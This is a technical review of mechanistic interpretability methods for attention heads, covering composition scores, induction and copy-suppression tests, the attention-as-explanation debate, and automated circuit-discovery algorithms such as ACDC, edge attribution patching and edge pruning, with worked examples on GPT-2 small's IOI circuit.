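Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, also began with the ordinary composition score on GPT-2 small and found it too noisy to use. Heads known to interact in the IOI circuit did not reliably score higher than random heads. Merullo et al. suspected that two heads communicate through only a few directions, which the score for the whole head obscures.

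A singular value decomposition splits the OV matrix of a head into 64 components:

```
W_OV = Σ_k s_k · u_k v_kᵀ
```

Component k reads one direction, v_k, and writes one direction, u_k, with strength s_k. It has a composition score of its own. For K-composition this simplifies to

```
score of component k = ‖W_QK u_k‖ / ‖W_QK‖
```

The strength s_k cancels, so a weak component can score as highly as a strong one. In the three-dimensional example, each later head would score 0.71 with the component it can read and 0 with the other. The strengths of the later head's directions still affect the score, unless we split that head too.

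Splitting each head into components made the signal much clearer. Merullo and colleagues found that component 2 of head 8.6 (written 8.6.2, counting from zero) composes with the queries of name mover 9.9 five standard deviations more strongly than the average component of head 8.6. The other S-inhibition heads also have one or two components that stand out. Components 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 of duplicate-token head 3.0 compose with the values of the S-inhibition heads. On sequences of random tokens, the directions of these two components separate repeated tokens from new ones quite well.

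They found no such outlier for K-composition between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5. This may be because the key has to identify which of about 50,000 tokens came before, while a signal that picks the first or second name fits in one dimension. This would also explain why the projection kernel, which adds up overlap over all 64 dimensions, gives high scores to links from 4.11 to induction heads.

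Merullo and colleagues then tried to recover the IOI circuit from the weights. Starting from component 7.9.6, they looked for the heads with the highest scores into and out of it, and most of the heads they expected stood out. However, they chose the starting point from the published circuit and judged the result by eye. This shows that the weights contain traces of a known circuit, but not yet that someone could find an unknown one this way.

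Their causal tests are stronger evidence. They defined an inhibition score for head 9.9 as its attention to the indirect object minus its attention to the first mention of the subject. The score averaged about 0.7 in the intact model.

- **Removing one component.** Setting the singular value of the best-scoring component to zero generally reduced the inhibition score by 7 to 14%, although removing the one in head 7.3 had little effect.
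- **Keeping one component.** With only the best-scoring component left in each S-inhibition head, the score was about 0.3. With only the component that has the largest singular value, it was 0.04, so the direction a head writes most strongly need not be the one that matters for the task.
- **Setting the signal by hand.** They replaced the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of the direction that 8.10.1 writes. Scaling it one way made 9.9 avoid the first name, and scaling it the other way made 9.9 avoid the second, whichever of them was the subject. Random heads and unrelated components did not do this.

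The last result is evidence for the position signal that Wang and colleagues inferred from patching. The inserted vector came from the weights and contained no information about the names in the prompt, yet it determined which position in the sentence the name mover avoided.

Merullo and colleagues also measured the model's output, since a change in attention doesn't necessarily change the answer. Patching these directions between closely matched prompts reduced the logit difference by 97.5% and flipped the answer on 35% of prompts. The direction that Makelov and colleagues derived from the name movers' attention scores had reduced it by 111.5% and flipped the answer on 45.1%. Directions chosen from the weights came fairly close to one chosen for its effect on the task.

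The same components also affect a task in which GPT-2 small has to name the one item missing from a repeated list. Setting three of these components to values chosen for the correct item's position raised accuracy on three-item lists from 64% to 86%. The experimenters had to know the correct answer to choose the values, so the gain shows what the components control but isn't a usable improvement.

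### What weights alone cannot show

**Use on given prompts.** A high score means that a later head can read what an earlier one writes. But on a particular prompt, the earlier head may attend to something irrelevant, or write at a position where the later head does not read. Merullo and colleagues found several components with previously undescribed links to the attention of name mover 9.9. Component 8.3.0 had the highest score of these, but removing it lowered the inhibition score on IOI by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 seems to attend to words that could plausibly continue the text, such as "pork" after "I am eating". When they added its output direction to the residual stream on web text, the effect on 9.9 was small on average and inconsistent between examples. Researchers therefore still have to test a high-scoring connection on the prompts in question, for example by path patching.

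Heads that do little of interest can also have high composition scores. With the projection kernel, head 4.7 of GPT-2 small looks like a hub that reads from many earlier heads and feeds many later ones, but Yamagiwa and colleagues found that it mostly attends to its own position. It may only pass on information that the residual stream already carries, and they leave open what it adds.

Composition scores based on norms or squared cosines are never negative, so they don't indicate the direction of an effect. The score between an S-inhibition head and a name mover would be the same if the signal increased the name mover's attention to the subject instead of reducing it.

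The mean subtraction and learned gains in layer normalisation are fixed linear operations, so researchers can fold them into a head's weights before measuring composition. They can't fold in the rescaling, because it varies with the prompt. Elhage and colleagues treat the rescaling as a variable weight on the paths, and warn that it makes paths through different layers hard to compare. Since folding can change composition scores considerably, researchers should state whether they did it.

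**Rotary positions.** Many newer models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. The attention score then contains a different matrix for each distance between tokens:

```
score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R_(j−i) W_K x_j
```

Models with rotary position embeddings have no single QK matrix, so Merullo and colleagues could not compute their Q- and K-composition scores for these models. V-composition is unaffected. The projection kernel can also still be used, because the rotation happens after the head has read the residual stream and does not change which directions it reads. But the kernel cannot show at which distances a match would produce a high attention score. A separate problem arises in models where several heads share key and value weights, since those heads get identical scores for keys and values.

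**Intervening MLPs.** Multiplying the matrices of two heads covers only the direct route through the residual stream, so two heads that interact strongly through an MLP can have a score near zero. This may partly explain why the projection kernel misses some of the links that Wang and colleagues found by path patching, since they let the MLPs recompute. Two heads can also have a high score but interact little, because other components may erase the signal before it reaches the later head. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some MLP neurons and heads erase information by writing its negative.

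## Reading attention patterns and testing what a head does

Path patching and composition scores show which heads are connected, but not what a head does with the information it reads. To find out, researchers usually start by looking at where the head attends. Most labels, such as "previous-token head", describe an attention pattern, but a pattern alone doesn't establish what the head does.

### What a pattern shows and how it misleads

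Each row of an attention pattern shows how much weight a head gives to each attended position when it writes to one position in the text. For example, the S-inhibition heads put an average weight of 0.51 on the second "John" when they write to the last token. These weights are exact, but they don't show the size or content of what the head moves.

Since each row must sum to 1, a head that finds nothing to match still has to attend somewhere. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads then use certain tokens, often the first one in the text, as a resting position. The value vectors there are small, so the head adds little to the residual stream despite the large weight. They therefore plot value-weighted attention, which multiplies each weight by the length of the value vector at that position:

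```
value-weighted attention from i to j = A_ij · ‖v_j‖        v_j = W_V x_j
```

An invented head at the end of the IOI sentence shows the difference.

| Attended token | Attention | Length of value vector | Product | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 7% |
| Mary | 0.3 | 4 | 1.20 | 74% |
| John | 0.1 | 3 | 0.30 | 19% |

The raw pattern suggests that the head's role involves the start of the sentence, while the weighted pattern suggests that it moves information from "Mary". *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, credits Kobayashi and colleagues with a similar correction.

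Weighting attention by the length of the value vector v_j is only a partial correction, because length doesn't capture direction. A long vector may point in a direction that no later component reads, and two long vectors may cancel. The output matrix can also stretch some value vectors more than others, so the length of W_OV x_j is a safer weight than the length of v_j. For questions about a single answer, direct logit attribution for each attended position is more informative than either length.

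Weighting also doesn't account for the information that position *j* holds beyond token *j* itself. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings mostly occupy a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves room for information about other tokens. The patching experiments showed that the S-inhibition heads mainly read where the name "John" first appeared, although their attention pattern would lead us to guess that they read the name itself at its second mention.

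The same applies to keys. An induction head's attention pattern doesn't show that the head relies on a previous-token head, and someone who looked only at the previous-token head would have no reason to connect it with repetition.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Before anyone traced circuits in language models, researchers had argued about whether attention weights show which input words matter for a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this across a range of language tasks in *Attention is not Explanation*. They found that the weights often failed to correlate with gradient-based measures of importance. They could also find very different attention distributions that gave equivalent predictions. They concluded that standard attention modules do not provide meaningful explanations.

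In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that this search detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them. Those parameters constrain the attention weights, so the trained network might never produce an alternative distribution found this way. They also argued that attention can be a valid explanation without being the only one. They proposed four tests, one of which uses a small diagnostic network to check whether the learned attention weights are useful outside the original model.

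Different attention patterns can produce the same output. If three positions have the value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give the output (0.5, 0.5), and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1. For a head with 64-dimensional values, such alternatives always exist once the head can attend to more than 65 positions, because a change in the weights then has more degrees of freedom than constraints. In the 14-token IOI sentence, they may not exist. *Order in the Court* mentions a method by Brunner and colleagues that deals with this redundancy. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) similarly isolates the part of the attention matrix that affects the output, and argues that the formal case against attention weights is incorrect.

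The finding that attention and gradients agree poorly is also weaker than it looks, because the error may lie in the gradients. When an induction head puts nearly all its attention on one token, its softmax is saturated, and a small change in the key hardly changes the attention weights. Elhage and colleagues point out that a gradient method would then give little credit to the token before the attended one, although the head depends on it.

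*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that the original papers by Jain and Wallace and by Wiegreffe and Pinter rest mainly on experiments, and the general question of whether attention explains a model's output is still open. Claims about what a head does don't require settling that question. Jain and Wallace's result rules out inferring a word's importance from attention alone, which would be a mistake in a transformer anyway because heads in different layers compose. A claim that head 9.9 copies "Mary" combines the head's attention pattern with separate evidence about what the head writes and whether the answer depends on it. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies to interventions, because if we change where a head attends, the new pattern should be one the model can produce. Vig and colleagues met this condition by taking the attention weights from a run on another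 prompt.

### Tests on repeated random tokens

The standard test of whether a head is an induction head uses a repeated sequence of random tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two properties it shows on such a sequence. Prefix matching means the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Copying means the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

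Repeated random tokens test whether a head responds to repetition. On ordinary text, a head may attend to an earlier word because that word would plausibly come next, whether or not the sequence has occurred before. A random sequence has no plausible next word, so only the repetition can guide the head.

Wang and colleagues applied this to the IOI heads. They drew 100 random tokens, repeated the sequence once, and averaged three entries of each head's attention pattern, using only positions in the second half for the last two.

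| Score | Attention from position i to | IOI heads that score highly |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | i − 1 | 4.11 and 2.2, the two highest in the model |
| Duplicate-token | i − 100, the same token's earlier occurrence | 3.0 and 0.1, both in the top three |
| Induction | i − 99, the token after that occurrence | 5.5 and 6.9, both in the top five |

A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.007 on either of the last two measures. Random tokens contain neither names nor grammar, so these results support labels that came from one kind of sentence. The test for copying projected each head's output onto the unembedding vector of the next token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the 20 that contributed most to the right token.

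Head 0.10, the third duplicate-token head, failed this test, which used random tokens. On web text it attends strongly to the current token, but if that token is a repeated name, it attends to the earlier occurrence. A head that fails the test on random tokens may therefore still play this role on the prompts under study.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes "concept-level" induction heads, which copy whole words that span several tokens and contribute to tasks such as translating a word. Token-level induction heads work alongside them and are vital for copying nonsense. Ablating the token-level heads made models paraphrase text they would otherwise have repeated verbatim. A sequence of unrelated tokens contains few whole words to copy, so a search that uses one will tend to miss the concept-level heads and find only the token-level ones.

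The scores vary continuously, although Olsson and colleagues see a clear subset of heads far above chance. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that about 3% of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads, or roughly 30, scored 0.3 or more for prefix matching, and the highest scored 0.98. The study used 50 random tokens, excluding the 4% most common and 4% least common, and averaged over five sequences. Olsson and colleagues forgot the start-of-sequence token in their copying test and report that, without it, some heads that match prefixes on real text get anomalously low scores. A likely reason is that these heads had lost their resting position.

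Several studies measure only prefix matching. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) justifies this with a result from Bansal and colleagues, who pruned heads in ascending order of copying score and saw total copying capacity fall almost linearly from the first heads on. If nearly every head copies a little, a copying score can't pick out the induction heads. But prefix matching alone doesn't show whether a head raises or lowers the logit of the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues found "anti-induction" heads, which match a repeated prefix but lower the logit of the token that followed it. These heads could pass a prefix-matching test and would fail only a copying test.

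A stricter check replaces the head's attention pattern with the one its label implies. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tried this in two-layer models without MLPs and reported the results in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. For the previous-token head, exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss increase caused by ablating the head, so the label was a nearly complete description of where it attends. For the induction head, a pattern that attends to exact matches, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65%. Also allowing matches on two preceding tokens added another 10%, which left about a quarter of the effect unexplained.

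### Does the head copy?

We can also look for copying in the weights, without choosing a text. For a head that reads token embeddings directly, the matrix

```
M = W_U W_OV W_E
```

has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. Column *a* lists how much the head changes each logit if it attends fully to token *a*. Copying should make the diagonal entries large and positive. Since the matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, Elhage and colleagues summarise it by its eigenvalues, as in their check of the induction heads. A positive one might belong, for example, to plural words against singular ones. A common score divides the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) uses such a score, and an ideal induction head gets 1.

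For random weights, positive and negative eigenvalues are about equally common, so a strong positive bias is good evidence. In a one-layer model, 10 of 12 heads appeared to copy by this standard, and inspection of the larger entries agreed. It isn't proof, however. Take a vocabulary of two names and this matrix:

| Effect on the logit of | Attending to Mary | Attending to John |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | −1 | −2 |
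| John | 3 | 4 |

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the score is 1, the maximum. Yet the head favours "John" over "Mary" by 4 when it attends to "Mary", and by 6 when it attends to "John". The eigenvalues and the diagonal entries have the same sum, here 3, so positive eigenvalues show only that tokens raise their own logits on average. The head can favour "John" in both cases because the eigenvectors are far from perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues warn about such cases and suggest also looking at the diagonal, or counting how often a token is among those its own column raises most.

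Token-by-token measures can be too narrow, because some heads copy information other than tokens. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose the right pronoun.

Wang and colleagues used a count of this kind, restricted to names, to test the name movers. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, and converted the result to logits. This simulates the head attending only to that name. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name had one of the five highest logits. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When the sign of the OV matrix was reversed, the negative name movers scored 98% and an average head 12%. So both kinds of head attend to names,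 but name movers raise the logit of the name they attend to, while negative name movers lower it.

The copy score is limited because it uses the stream after the first layer, while the name movers are in layers 9 and 10 and read a stream that contains the output of many more layers. Wang and colleagues therefore also examined the heads on 500 real IOI prompts, comparing the attention a name received with how far the head wrote in the direction of that name's logit. The correlation was above 0.81. Some correlation is built in, since a head's output is its attention multiplied by what the OV matrix writes, but the sign and strength of the correlation are still informative. The copy score shows that the weights can copy a name, and the correlation shows that the heads do so on these prompts. Neither shows that the model's answer depends on this copying, so the evidence from path patching is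 still needed.

### How a role changed on ordinary text

All this evidence about the negative name movers concerned names. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads help the model "hedge" and so avoid a large loss when it is wrong. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them, head 10.7, on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, and arrived at a more general rule.

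In the prompt "All's fair in love and", early layers predict that "love" will come again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" because it is the predicted word, and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism isn't specific to names. In the IOI sentence, the name movers in layer 9 predict "Mary", so 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. The head seemed to work against the right answer only because the name movers had copied the right answer.

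McDougall and colleagues first examined the head's behaviour on a sample from the 5% of completions where it had the greatest effect. These completions account for half of the head's reduction in loss. In 80% of the samples, a word from the context was among the model's ten most likely predictions at the head's input, the two tokens the head attended to most, and the ten tokens it suppressed most.

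They then tested the two halves of the mechanism in the weights. For the OV matrix, they used the output of the first MLP as each token's effective embedding. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token made it one of the ten tokens the head suppressed most. For the QK matrix, they set the query to the direction that predicts a given token and checked which token the head would attend to most. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, it was that same token. The match was much weaker when they used embeddings for both query and key. This counts against the explanation that the head simply matches similar vectors, which was a possibility because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens.

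Finally, they measured how much of the head's behaviour the rule covers by deleting everything else the head does. From each attended token they kept only the part of the output that lowers that token's own logit. They also kept only the 5% of source tokens that the model most strongly predicted at that point, and mean-ablated the rest. With D for the average KL divergence from the intact model:

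```
effect explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(head's direct effect mean-ablated)
```

With both restrictions, the rule explained 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the logits. Restricting only what the head writes gave 81.1%, and restricting only where it attends gave 95.2%, so most of the unexplained part lies in what it writes. These figures leave out indirect effects, but most of the head's effect on the loss is direct. The rule also doesn't predict how strongly the head will act in a given context. McDougall and colleagues found that the head's queries respond to more than the direction of the predicted token.

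The more general role also explains why 10.7 was the strongest anti-induction head in GPT-2 small on repeated random tokens. The repetition makes the model predict a copy, which the head suppresses. Wang and colleagues had already seen the negative name movers push against the right token on such sequences, and suspected that these heads do more than IOI. Their guess about hedging has not been refuted. Removing the direct effect of 10.7 turned the model from slightly overconfident to underconfident, but McDougall and colleagues say this may be a side effect of suppressing copies.

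### Groups of heads that attend together

Attention statistics can be used to propose a circuit without the slow work of inspecting every pattern by hand. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) tested whether groups of heads found this way matter to the model. For each of 2,000 texts, Xu recorded every head's largest attention weight at one position, and marked the head as focused if that weight was above its median across the texts. A statistical model then estimated how strongly the focus of each pair of heads was linked, given all the others, and a clustering algorithm divided the heads into groups. Xu used known head types to choose among the clusterings, so the search was not entirely unsupervised.

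The "closure test" zero-ablates one group of heads and compares the damage with that from ablating five random sets of the same size. The inputs were synthetic repetitions or natural text. The models were Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE-1B-7B. The last is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many alternative MLPs.

| Model and texts | Heads removed | Change in loss | Change in loss, random sets (mean ± standard deviation) | Change in the right token's logit |
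|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | −1.57 |
| Pythia, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | −0.64 |
| OLMo, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | −4.88 |
| Pythia, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | −3.00 |
| OLMoE, natural, texts used to find the group | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | −1.52 |
| OLMoE, natural, other texts | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 ± 0.07 | +0.24 |

Xu counts the first four rows as passes, the second a weak one. The synthetic tests are weak evidence about induction because the models could hardly do the task even before any heads were removed. OLMo got 1% right, and both losses were close to the 10.8 that uniform guessing over 50,000 tokens would give. The natural-text results are better evidence. Removing the group in OLMo cut accuracy from 28% to 10%, while removing each of the five random sets slightly improved the loss. Xu puts the group's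 effect on the loss 36 standard deviations from the random sets, but a standard deviation estimated from five values is too uncertain to take that number literally.

In OLMoE, clustering on all the natural texts together recovered no known head types. When Xu grouped the texts by how the router had treated them, the clusters in one group agreed with known types. The agreement was 3.05 standard deviations above the average for random groupings, and none of ten random groupings reached it. But removing the heads improved the model's predictions, and improved them more on texts outside the group. Heads can focus on the same texts because they respond to the same input, even if their output doesn't help produce the answer.

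On the texts used to find the group, the ablation made the right token more probable, even though its logit fell by 1.52 (last column). Xu recommends this logit as the main measure, and by that measure the ablation did harm. But loss depends on the right token's logit relative to all the others. Since the loss fell by 0.65, the logarithm of the sum of all exponentiated logits must have fallen by 2.17. The same arithmetic applies to Pythia on natural text, where Xu reads the small change in loss as a sign that later layers rebuild the missing signal. The other logits may instead have fallen by nearly as much as the right one. Accuracy fell there from 28% to 21%, so the group still seems to matter.

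Xu also followed known types of heads through training. After one billion tokens, the previous-token heads in Pythia already attended to the previous token 74 times as strongly as to a random position, but removing them lowered the loss. After two billion tokens, the heads in OLMo that would later attend to the start of the text did not yet favour that position, but removing them reduced accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than removing random heads did. Xu's use of zero ablation may exaggerate such effects.

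## Searching for the circuit automatically

Attention statistics can suggest which heads belong together, but not which heads feed into which others. Wang and colleagues traced those connections by hand, one receiver at a time. Several methods now automate the search, and they differ mainly in how they reduce the computation it requires.

Patching each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small once takes little compute. Testing edges takes more, because each edge needs its own run. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if the nodes also include the MLPs, the input and the logits, and CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code, has 3.88 million. Testing every edge separately would still be incomplete, because the effect of one edge depends on the others. Ideally, a researcher would test sets of edges, but the 144 heads alone form about 2 × 10⁴³ sets.

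### Deleting edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced the search over sets with a single pass over the edges. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with the full graph and works back from the output:

```
H = full graph
for each node v, from the output to the input:
    for each edge w → v in H:
        if KL(model ‖ H without w → v) − KL(model ‖ H) < τ:
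            delete w → v from H
return H
```

A deleted edge carries the value it has on the corrupted prompt. Each test runs with all earlier deletions in place and compares the output with the intact model's. The threshold τ sets the size of the circuit, but it doesn't usefully limit the final KL divergence, because thousands of deletions can each add slightly less than τ.

On IOI, a run with τ = 0.0575 on 50 prompts from one template took eight minutes on one GPU. It treated each head as one node, without separate queries, keys and values. The run kept nine heads, all of which are among the 26 in the published circuit. They come from only three of the circuit's seven classes, and the paper is inconsistent about whether previous-token heads are one of the three. Larger runs that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours.

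ACDC has difficulty finding the negative name movers. If it maximises the logit difference, deleting one of these heads improves the score, so ACDC never keeps it. With KL divergence, ACDC found them only at much lower thresholds. At τ = 0.00398 it kept 443 edges, including some between the negative heads. It also included several heads that Wang and colleagues had not found, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

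The order of the tests can also change which circuit ACDC finds. If either of two heads is enough for the behaviour, ACDC deletes the one it tests first and then has to keep the other. Conmy and colleagues saw the order affect their results in one case. Running ACDC in two orders is a simple check for this redundancy.

"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" scored ACDC by how well it separated the edges of published circuits from all other edges as the threshold τ varied, measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the docstring task, a four-layer model has to complete a variable name in the description of a Python function.

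| Measure and replacement value | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, corrupted prompt | 0.869 | 0.853 | 0.982 |
| Task's own measure, corrupted prompt | 0.589 | 0.461 | 0.972 |
| KL divergence, zero | 0.539 | 0.701 | 0.906 |

For IOI, either change lowers the score from good to little better than chance, so anyone reporting an ACDC circuit needs to state both choices as well as the threshold.

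### Estimating every edge from one gradient

Attribution patching avoids separate runs by estimating all the effects at once. Let *e* be an activation and M the measure. If the change in *e* is small, M changes roughly in a straight line:

```
M(e_corrupted) − M(e_clean) ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂M/∂e
```

One forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass through the clean run gives the gradients for every activation in the model.

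Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended this to edges. A node's input is a sum, so replacing the output of node u along a single edge shifts the input of v by exactly the change in u's output. This gives

```
effect of edge u → v ≈ (output of u, corrupted − output of u, clean) · ∂M/∂(input of v)
```

Edge attribution patching (EAP) ranks edges by the absolute value of this score, averaged over prompt pairs, and keeps the top k. It can't use the KL divergence from the clean run as its measure. That divergence is never negative and is zero on the clean run, so the clean run is a minimum, where every gradient and therefore every score is zero. Syed and colleagues used measures such as logit difference instead.

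They report a higher average AUC than ACDC's over the three tasks, with a small fraction of the computation. They overstate the difference in computation by saying that the number of forward passes in ACDC grows exponentially with the number of nodes. ACDC tests each edge at most once, so the number of passes grows with the number of edges, which is roughly the square of the number of nodes.

EAP's estimates were poor. On the docstring task, they explained only 27% of the variance in the effects measured by exact patching. For the edge with the highest estimate, the logit difference rose quickly at first as the activation moved from its clean value towards its corrupted one, then levelled off, so the gradient at the clean value overestimated the edge's effect. Syed and colleagues recommend running ACDC on the edges that EAP keeps, which gave better results than EAP alone.

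### Why a gradient can miss an important head

The opposite error, a gradient that is too flat, is more dangerous for circuits of attention heads. For example, an invented name mover attends only to "Mary" and "John". Its score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" is s, so its attention to "Mary" is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), and it adds 4 times that attention to the logit difference. On the clean prompt s is 8, and the head puts 99.97% of its attention on "Mary". An earlier head causes this through its effect on the query, and patching that effect lowers s to 0, which splits the attention evenly.

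| Method | Estimated change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Exact patching | −2.00 |
| Gradient at the clean run | −0.01 |
| Average gradient over 5 points | −1.20 |
| Average gradient over 20 points | −1.80 |
| Recomputed attention, then gradient | −2.00 |

The softmax is saturated, as with the induction heads discussed above, so the gradient is nearly zero even though the full change removes half of the head's contribution. The earlier head would therefore rank near the bottom. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit act on the name movers through this kind of connection.

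Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, respond with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean values, some of which lie where the softmax still responds. Seth and colleagues give this version of the score:

```
(output of u, clean − output of u, corrupted) · (1/m) Σ_k gradient at: corrupted + (k/m)(clean − corrupted)
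```

The gradient is with respect to the input of v, and k runs from 1 to m. The sign is the reverse of the one above. With enough steps, the scores of all edges into v add up to the effect of replacing v's whole input, but each edge's score may differ from what exact patching would give. Because most of the points lie away from the clean run, EAP-IG can also use KL divergence.

AtP\* (Kramár et al., 2024) instead computes the new attention weights exactly after a query or key changes, and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. This gives the last row of the table, which is exact only because the rest of the example is linear. AtP\* also addresses a second failure, in which a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time.

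### Learning which edges to keep

Both ACDC and EAP judge edges one by one. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, train a mask over all edges together. The model's weights stay fixed, and every edge from node j to node i gets a number z between 0 and 1 that mixes its clean value y with its corrupted value ỹ:

```
input to node i = Σ_j [ z_ji · y_j + (1 − z_ji) · ỹ_j ]
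```

Gradient descent then adjusts the masks to minimise the KL divergence from the full model, plus a penalty that pushes the share of deleted edges towards a target. During training the method draws each mask from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or 1, and at the end it rounds every mask to 0 or 1. Very small circuits were hard to reach with edge masks alone, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a mask for each node, which can remove all of that node's outgoing edges at once.

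Each edge's gradient depends on the current state of the other edges, so this method can detect when two edges matter only together. It needs more memory because each node receives its own mixture, so the model can no longer use one running sum.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on IOI prompts from 30 templates. Each circuit kept about 3.4% of the edges, and they measured KL divergence on prompts they had not used in the search.

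| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Edge pruning optimises KL divergence directly, which gives it an advantage over EAP in this table, but its circuits also had higher logit differences. The three methods were much closer on prompts from a single template. A greedy search or a linear estimate may therefore be good enough for uniform prompts but not for varied ones.

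The method also works on much larger models, but it takes a lot of compute. Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 H100 GPUs to search CodeLlama-13B for circuits that evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True". With an instruction in the prompt, a circuit with 1,041 edges reached 79.25% accuracy, compared with 82% for the whole model. Despite this similar accuracy, the circuit gave the same answer as the model on only 90% of the items. Bhaskar and colleagues explained only a small region of the circuit.

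### Contextual decomposition

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, split a head's output into a relevant part β (its deviation from the head's mean output) and an irrelevant part γ (the mean itself). They carry both parts through the later layers by fixed rules that keep β + γ equal to the model's real activation. A source head's relevance to a later head is the size of β at the later head divided by the size of γ there. The method uses neither gradients nor a separate patch for each connection. The search starts at the output, adds the most relevant heads, removes any whose removal improves the circuit, and repeats from the heads it has added.

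The relevant and irrelevant parts add up exactly to the original score, but how the rules divide the score between them is a convention. Suppose an attention score is the product of a key of 3 and a query of 4, and 1 unit of each is relevant. The rules count 1 × 1 = 1 as relevant and the other 11 as irrelevant. But removing the relevant parts of the key and query would lower the score from 12 to 2 × 3 = 6.

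A head that acts only at the last token adds nothing to the keys or values at "Mary" and "John", so these rules assign it no relevance for moving a name mover's attention from one name to the other. It can receive relevance only through what the name mover reads at the last token. An intervention is therefore needed to confirm high relevance.

Hsu and colleagues report that their method recovered the heads of the three published circuits with an average AUC of 97%. It ran in seconds, while ACDC often took hours. Because its score ignores sign, the method was especially good at finding negative and backup name movers, but it doesn't show whether a head helps or opposes the answer. The experiments covered only attention heads. The hand-made circuits still reproduced the model's behaviour better than automatic circuits of the same size.

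### Recent additions

Andersen and colleagues' accelerated path patching keeps the exact test but applies it to fewer heads, which it selects using two pruning scores. The first score multiplies the size of a head's weights by the difference between its clean and corrupted activations. The second uses the ordinary activations instead, because the activations of some necessary heads hardly differ between the two prompts. The method runs path patching only on heads that either score keeps. This pruning removes 56% of the heads on average and reduces the running time by 60% to 93%.

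The fast method cannot recover a head that it drops in the first stage. This did little harm for IOI in GPT-2 small, where it found 18 of the 21 heads that full path patching selected. Its circuit did, however, restore 82% of the logit difference instead of 97%. In GPT-2 large, it found fewer than half of the 193 heads that full path patching selected, and its circuit restored 68% instead of 93%.

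In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a single policy by reinforcement learning to prune circuits for any behaviour. EAP-IG first selects 3,000 edges. The policy then cuts between 1 and 30 edges at a time, or all the edges leaving one component, and determines when to stop. The reward increases as the circuit gets smaller, but drops by more if the circuit's match with the model falls below a target. Khadka trained the policy on variants of three tasks and tested it on seven others.

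The table gives circuit sizes for a score of at least 0.9, where 1 means the same output as the full model and 0 means the output after cutting every edge. For EAP-IG, it shows the better of two results, one from scoring edges by the task's logit or probability difference and one from scoring them by KL divergence.

| Behaviour | ACDC: edges (forward passes) | EAP-IG: edges | Policy: edges |
|---|---|---|---|
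| IOI | 211 (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Greater-than | 84 (4,383) | 100 | 464 |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 (4,155) | 100 | 390 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 (7,682) | target not reached with 3,000 | 290 |
| Country and capital | best score 0.72 | 3,000 | best score 0.89 |

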